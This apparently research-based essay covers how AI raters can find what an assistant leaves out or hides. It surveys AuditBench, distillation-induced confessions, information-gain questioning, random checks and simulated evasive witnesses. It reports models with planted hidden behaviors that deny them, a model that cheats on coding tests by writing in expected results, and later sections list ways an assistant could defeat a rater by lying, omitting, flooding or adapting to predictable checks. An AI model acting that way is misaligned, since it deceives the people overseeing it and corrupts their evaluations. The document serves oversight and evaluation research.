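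Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a harder problem, because their auditor did not know what kind of secret to expect. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, and trained each model not to admit to its behavior. One model subtly favored Russia's interests when it discussed policy. Another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

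| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Behavior found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, writing as the user, or pre-written openings, with the agent making up its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Pre-written openings, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
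| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Across all the tools, the agent found the behavior 51.3 percent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with most tools than with ordinary chat. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has learned to hide something nobody planted.

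The same techniques raised the agent's success rate by 16 to 22 points when a helper wrote the prompts, but didn't raise it when the agent had to write its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

Agents also mishandled the leads they did get. Adjusting a model to be more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated those. In another case, a tool linked a model's internal activity to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, because the model's secret was that it cheated on impossible coding tasks by writing in the expected test results. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

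Good leads sometimes helped the agent as a lawyer would hope. One model flattered Anthropic's researchers, and when the helper had it write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat alone.

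An AI rater that receives a list of the assistant's searches may still fail to open the one that matters. Judge Lee similarly complained that the music publishers could have asked Anthropic how it got its books.

### Questioning a copy

If a model won't disclose a behavior, another model trained on its answers might. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) collected answers to ordinary chat requests from 14 of the AuditBench models. They used the answers to train fresh copies of the model those 14 were made from, a process called distillation, but did not train the copies to disclose the behaviors.

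The copies confessed anyway, much more often than the originals. Under the researchers' strongest instructions to disclose, the copies confessed 65 percent of the time on average and the originals 22 percent. With a neutral instruction, the rates were 16 percent and 4 percent. The figures for the copies are somewhat inflated because they use the highest rate each copy reached at any point in training, but the researchers report that the result holds under other ways of counting.

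They also checked whether the process produces false confessions. Copies of a model with no planted behavior almost never claimed 12 of the 14 behaviors, and claimed the other two 16.5 percent of the time. Removing every training answer that openly displayed the behavior made no significant difference, so the copies must have learned it from subtler patterns. For some behaviors, confessions rose early in training and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues think these copies learned the behavior first and the habit of hiding it later.

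The method depends heavily on the copy being closely related to the original. A smaller model with a different base confessed only 18 percent of the time after the same training. The rate was only 7 percent for copies of models that had received a tougher kind of training against confession.

A developer could use distillation to investigate a model before releasing it. Distillation is much less useful to a rater scoring a single answer. At best, it might reveal that an assistant tends to leave out unfavorable sources, but not which source it left out from that answer.

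### A document the assistant leaves out

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant whether theophylline is safe for a child with a virus, and the assistant says yes. If the assistant cites a review article that the rater can't open, the rater still knows the article exists and can ask for the relevant passage, like the judges in the hidden-story experiments.

Or training might have biased the assistant toward a drug's manufacturer, though the assistant denies it. No document records the bias, but the rater can look for it by running the assistant again with other drugs and companies, as the AuditBench agent did.

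Suppose the assistant's search returned five papers, one of which warned of seizures, and its answer cited only the other four. The rater has no reason to think there was a fifth. Running the assistant again may produce a different search, and a confession about its general habits would not identify the paper. But if the search tool keeps a log, the log will list the paper regardless of what the assistant says about it.

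The experiments with hidden stories and secret-keeping models did not test this situation. The dishonest consultants come closest, since they left out passages they had read. But their judges knew that there was exactly one story, that one of two answers was right, and that the consultant might be lying. A rater may know none of this, and an assistant may leave out a paper through carelessness or lack of space. The judges' error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a rater would miss an omitted search result.

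The judges also had no log to demand. If a judge asked whether any passage contradicted the consultant, the consultant could reply with another favorable quotation. An assistant that has to list the five papers its search returned could hide an unfavorable one only by leaving it off the list, and the rater could catch that by comparing the list with the search tool's log.

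## How could an AI rater learn what to demand?

A search log can show that an assistant left out a paper, but a long task may produce thousands of log entries, and a rater that scores many answers can't read them all. It has to choose what to request. Statisticians compare possible questions by their expected information gain, which is how much, in bits, the answer should reduce uncertainty on average.

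### What a question is worth

Suppose a record is equally likely to be in any of eight places. The uncertainty about *n* equally likely possibilities is log₂ *n* bits, so the rater starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If it asks whether the record is in one of four named places, either answer leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the question yields 1 bit of information. If it asks about a single place, it has a one-in-eight chance of locating the record. Otherwise seven places remain, or 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty afterward is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so this question yields only about 0.54 bits.

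Wrong answers reduce the gain. For a yes-or-no question, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later*, calculate it as

H(*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*) − H(*ε*)

Here *p* is the chance that the true answer is yes, *ε* is the share of answers that are wrong at random, and H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) is the uncertainty about an event with probability *x*. The formula takes the rater's uncertainty about the reply and subtracts the part that comes from errors. If *p* = 1/2 and a tenth of answers are wrong, the question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

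The table also includes two answerers who hide the record by saying "no" or "nowhere" when the truth would reveal it. One does this half of the time, and the other always does.

| Question | Always truthful | Wrong a tenth of the time | Hides the record half of the time | Always hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in one of these four places? | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Is it in this one place? | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
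| Which place is it in? | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 |

These figures assume that the rater knows how the answerer behaves. A rater that wrongly expects random errors from someone who always says no will still calculate a gain of 0.53 bits. If it asks about the half that holds the record, it will become 90 percent sure the record is in the other half.

The open question does best against every answerer except the one who always hides the record. In their experiment with a version of Battleship, Grand and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no questions because otherwise a player could just ask where all the ships were. Raters and lawyers writing interrogatories don't have that restriction, so they should usually begin by asking for a list.

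### How well models choose questions

Most experiments on choosing questions are guessing games. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 20 Questions with another model that knew the target. The guessing model lists possible targets, and a check removes any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions, and a program estimates the information gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate.

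With GPT-4o, this method identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 45 when the model wrote its own questions and 83 when a program picked whichever question split the candidates most evenly. Across six models and three categories, the method's success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than plain prompting's. Without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o identified only 25 animals, so a large part of the difficulty was keeping track of what the answers had already ruled out.

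A question that splits the candidates evenly can still be a poor choice if even someone who knew the target couldn't predict the reply. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The candidates may well divide on this, but the reply is close to a guess whoever the celebrity is, so it reveals almost nothing. A rater who asks "Did you search thoroughly?" has the same problem, because even someone who knew exactly what the assistant had done couldn't predict whether it would say yes.

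In the Battleship experiment, a captain looked for ships on a hidden eight-by-eight board and could ask up to 15 questions of a partner who saw it. Llama-4-Scout, a small model, could already have worked out the answers to 18.5 percent of its questions, and GPT-4o to 14.6 percent. Choosing questions by information gain nearly eliminated such redundant questions and raised the average gain to as much as 94 percent of the 0.53-bit limit. But better questions alone barely improved the models' shooting. Llama-4-Scout's targeting score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.37 to 0.76 only when the program also calculated where and when to shoot. With that help, the model beat human players in 82 percent of matched games. A rater could similarly obtain the right record and then fail to use it in its score.

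GPT-5 seldom wasted a question at Battleship and gained little from the method, so newer models may need less help with such games. But they still struggle with harder problems. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on 5,251 problems, from logic puzzles to medical diagnosis, that the models could solve only by asking for missing facts. The models nearly always recognized that a logic problem lacked something but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model chose exactly the right facts in more than 40 percent of the logic problems missing two, or in more than 20 percent of those missing three.

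The models also tended to stop asking too soon. A poor first question did little harm if the next one was good. On the logic and gene-regulation problems, models often learned more when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. That supports the lawyers' habit of sending a few narrow requests early and using the answers to write better ones, which a rater can't do if it sends all its requests at once.

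Training can improve a model's questions, at least in the games it trains on. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two models on 20 Questions, rewarding them for information gain and for naming the target quickly. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on new categories. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM because they didn't have to calculate information gain while playing. Training made little difference on a medical test in which the model questions a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and the larger model's hardly changed.

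Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that keeps a probability for each possible solution. The model's success rate at working out three hidden logic circuits rose from 0 to 93 percent. In a word-guessing game, a model that copied only the program's guesses needed 19.2 attempts on average, while one that also learned to write down which words were still possible needed 3.4. This suggests a rater should keep a written list of the records it thinks may exist. But models trained on two of the three games did no better at the third than an untrained model.

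The answerers in these experiments are mostly cooperative, and the set of possibilities is usually known. For example, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) gives its shopping assistant a fixed list of products before it questions a customer. In 20 Questions the model gets no list, but it only has to think of an animal it already knows. But a rater may need to find out about a kind of record it hasn't imagined, from an assistant that scores better by saying less.

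### Checks that don't depend on the answers

A rater can protect itself from an uncooperative assistant by choosing some of its checks at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person deciding whether to accept a language model's claim. It draws on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

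Their example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim means that the schedule meets *J* requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The reviewer lists the requirements before the questioning begins, picks one at random, and checks the relevant entries against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, it fails at least one requirement, so a correct check exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, regardless of the model's arguments for its claim.

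Suppose one of 50 requirements fails and a reviewer makes twenty independent random checks. All twenty miss the fault with probability (49/50)²⁰, or 67 percent, so the reviewer finds it about 33 percent of the time. If the reviewer never draws the same requirement twice, the chance of finding it rises to 40 percent. If five requirements fail, twenty independent checks find at least one of them 88 percent of the time. Random checks are good at catching widespread carelessness but may easily miss one well-chosen omission. Sampling a company's unproduced documents has the same weakness.

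The reviewer therefore needs many passed checks before accepting a claim. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a schedule with 100 requirements, a reviewer who carries out each check correctly nine times in ten would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 percent, but the reviewer in their example has time for only 20.

Zhang and colleagues also let the reviewer follow up on something suspicious, if the reviewer fixes in advance how often to make a random check instead. If half of the checks are random, each check exposes a fault in one of 50 requirements with probability at least 1/100, even if the follow-up questions achieve nothing. Over twenty checks, the guaranteed chance of finding the fault is 18 percent, down from 33 percent when every check is random. That reduction is reasonable if the suspicions are often right.

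The guarantee requires these random checks, and persuasive questioning doesn't replace them. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to difficult science questions while a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose its own challenges. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1 percent when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder exam, where Sonnet gave its own best answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones.

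A rater can use random checks only if it can list the requirements. To check that an answer fairly describes every study the assistant opened, the rater needs a complete log that the assistant can't edit and enough expertise to recognize a misleading description. Nobody can list the requirements for the claim that a drug is the best treatment, because the list would have to cover studies that the assistant never found. Random checks can therefore test an assistant's account of its evidence, but they can't establish that its recommendation is right.

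### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal, and its details are invented. A doctor asks an assistant which drug to give a patient. The assistant runs a search that returns 60 results, reads twelve studies, and recommends a drug, citing three of the studies. The rater sees the answer and the three citations. It can question the assistant and request entries from the log, but it can make only a few requests.

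The rater first asks what the assistant searched for and what it found:

> List every search you ran, in order, with the number of results. List every study you opened, with its main finding on benefit, its main finding on harm, and the number of patients.

The software running the assistant saves this account, so the assistant commits to it before learning which parts the rater will check. A simple program then compares the titles in the account with those in the log, and the rater first opens any study that is in the log but missing from the account.

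Next, the rater writes down what would change its score, such as a large trial in which the drug failed or a serious harm to patients like this one. It then asks about those possibilities. Suppose the account calls the seventh study "inconclusive on liver damage". The rater asks how many patients in each group had liver damage, and the assistant replies that twelve did with the drug and two did without it, in groups of equal size. The rater then requests the study and reads it. If the rater had asked only whether the evidence was mixed, the assistant could have answered "somewhat" without revealing those numbers.

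The rater then picks at random three of the eight uncited studies it hasn't read and compares each with the assistant's description. If only one of the eight descriptions is misleading, this check has a three-in-eight chance of finding it. If the rater does find a misleading description, it has reason to read the other five studies.

The rater should separately check the 48 results that the assistant never opened, because an assistant can avoid a damaging study by reading only its title. A random sample of five would include any particular study only about 10 percent of the time, so the rater should also search all 48 titles for the drug's name and the word "liver", which it now has a reason to look for.

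Finally, the rater scores the answer by how much the missing evidence would change it. Leaving out a study that repeats the cited ones shouldn't lower the score, but leaving out the liver damage should, because that evidence might reverse the recommendation.

With only twelve studies, a rater could reasonably read them all, and the experiments with hidden stories suggest it would judge better if it did. The procedure is more useful when the log lists hundreds of documents. It also depends on what the log records. If the search tool records queries but not results, the rater can't tell what the assistant saw.

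### Training a rater to use it

A developer could train a rater on cases where someone already knows what is missing. For each case, experts would read the assistant's full log and mark the decisive records, those that would change a careful reader's verdict. The developer would then write several versions of the answer: one that discusses the decisive records, one that omits them, and one that omits only studies that repeat others. The assistant would answer the rater's questions honestly in some cases, and in others the developer would tell it to deny, hedge or change the subject.

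Every rater should get the same budget, perhaps ten requests, and be rewarded for the number of decisive records it finds within it. Rewarding the number of decisive records per request would encourage raters to stop early, which models already tend to do. A rater that finds one record with its first request and quits would score 1, while a rater that finds three with six requests would score 0.5. Cases with nothing missing also need a reward for an accurate final score. Otherwise, the rater could learn to accuse every assistant of hiding something.

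Decisive records may be rare, so the rater would often get no reward and have little to learn from. Hartmann and colleagues address this with a reward for information gain, which gives credit for a good question even when the game is lost. But because their models seldom guessed at the target, they left this reward out for the first half of training. For a rater, the reward should count only reductions in uncertainty about the verdict. Otherwise, the rater could earn credit by learning where the assistant keeps its files.

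Tests of the trained rater should use subjects and kinds of omission that it never saw in training, since Li and colleagues found no transfer between games. They should also compare it with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed list of ten questions or drawing ten records at random. If the rater can't beat the fixed list, it hasn't learned to choose what to demand.

### Practice with difficult witnesses

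Most answerers in the question-choosing experiments never try to avoid a question, but lawyers have begun to build simulated witnesses that do. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes WitnessSim, a program for practicing depositions with simulated witnesses based on 300 transcripts from the national opioid litigation. The program tracks six witness traits, including composure, knowledge and verbosity, and adjusts them as the questions become more aggressive or touch on sensitive topics.

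In tests, 86 percent of the evasive witnesses were more evasive on sensitive questions than on trivial ones. When the questioner pressed for specifics, these witnesses stopped evading and gave a substantive answer 93.0 percent of the time, though 33.1 percent of the substantive final answers still included hedging. Combative witnesses gave usable testimony 97.7 percent of the time and almost always stayed hostile.

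A developer could give assistants in the training cases personalities like those of WitnessSim's characters. Two would be especially useful. The "inventive" witness doesn't know the facts and makes them up, while the "loquacious" one knows them and talks too much. Both give long, confident answers, but a rater should check the inventive one's claims against a record and ask the loquacious one a narrower question.

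It's less clear how closely these simulated witnesses resemble real ones. An associate and a senior litigator found their answers about as plausible as real testimony. A third lawyer, who had an engineering background and had worked on such simulations, picked the real testimony in 45 of 50 comparisons and called the other five ties. The simulated witnesses also varied less over a long session. Vetticaden and colleagues didn't test whether lawyers learn anything from the program, and they warn that practice with an unrealistically compliant witness may teach the wrong lessons. A rater trained on witnesses who nearly always give in may learn that persistence works, or learn to accept a specific answer even though it can still be false.

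### How an assistant could defeat the rater

Language models sometimes deny things they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports on models that lie about some facts, omit others or refuse to discuss them. In ordinary chat, three of these models lied more often than they refused to answer. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model with a hidden objective almost always denied having one when questioned. A version trained to report on itself often admitted to having one but wouldn't describe it.

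A rater should therefore give little weight to "there was nothing else" until the log confirms it. An admission is better evidence, since inventing a study that undermines its own answer is unlikely to raise an assistant's score. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) distinguishes lying about a fact from omitting it, and models a naive listener who assumes that whatever the speaker mentions is probably true. A rater that trains only with honest answerers may learn to make the same assumption.

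An assistant can also adapt to the rater. If it is trained on the rater's scores, it may face the same rater thousands of times. Suppose the rater always asks about side effects and never about unopened search results. Training could then favor assistants that leave damaging studies unopened, without anyone intending it. Random checks limit this, provided that software chooses them and the assistant can't predict which ones it will choose. They don't help if the assistant learns to word its searches so that damaging studies never appear in the results. The rater has to run its own search to catch that.

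An assistant can also defeat the rater by flooding it with material. If the assistant opens 400 studies instead of 50, the chance that twenty random checks find a single misleading description falls from 33 to about 5 percent. Qualcomm's 1.2 million marginal pages had a similar effect on Broadcom. The rater can respond by defining the list itself, for instance as every trial of the recommended drug in the log, so that irrelevant studies don't dilute the sample. It can also make the assistant rank the studies by how much each matters to the answer, so that placing a decisive study 300th would itself be a fault.

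Perhaps the most serious objection is that training cases contain only the omissions someone thought to plant. A developer who removes whole studies will train a rater to look for missing studies. Real assistants may instead misread a table, or ignore a pattern that appears only when several studies are read together. The same objection applies to the planted behaviors in AuditBench.

However, some natural omissions are easy to collect. A developer can run an ordinary assistant many times on the same question and look for runs that reached opposite answers. If one run relied on a study that another opened but didn't mention, the second run is a real example of an omission. This method misses any mistake that the assistant makes every time, so experts would still have to read some logs in full.

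### How a model differs from a sworn witness

Unlike a witness, who risks prosecution for lying under oath, an assistant faces only the penalties applied in training. If the developer penalizes only the false answers that the rater catches, the assistant may learn to give false answers that the rater misses. The developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure how often the assistant's account is false.

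An assistant may also give a false account without trying to conceal anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer. If the rater asks why the assistant left out the liver study, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the omission. A human witness can do this too, but a company that sends one under Rule 30(b)(6) has a duty to find out the facts first. A rater is better off asking what the assistant opened, which can be checked against a log, than why it did what it did.

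On the other hand, a developer can save a copy of the assistant just before the questioning and put a differently worded question to each of ten copies, which no lawyer can do with a witness. If one copy mentions the liver study and nine don't, the rater has learned of a study to request. But the copies all had the same training, so if it taught them to deny that the study exists, ten denials provide little more evidence than one.
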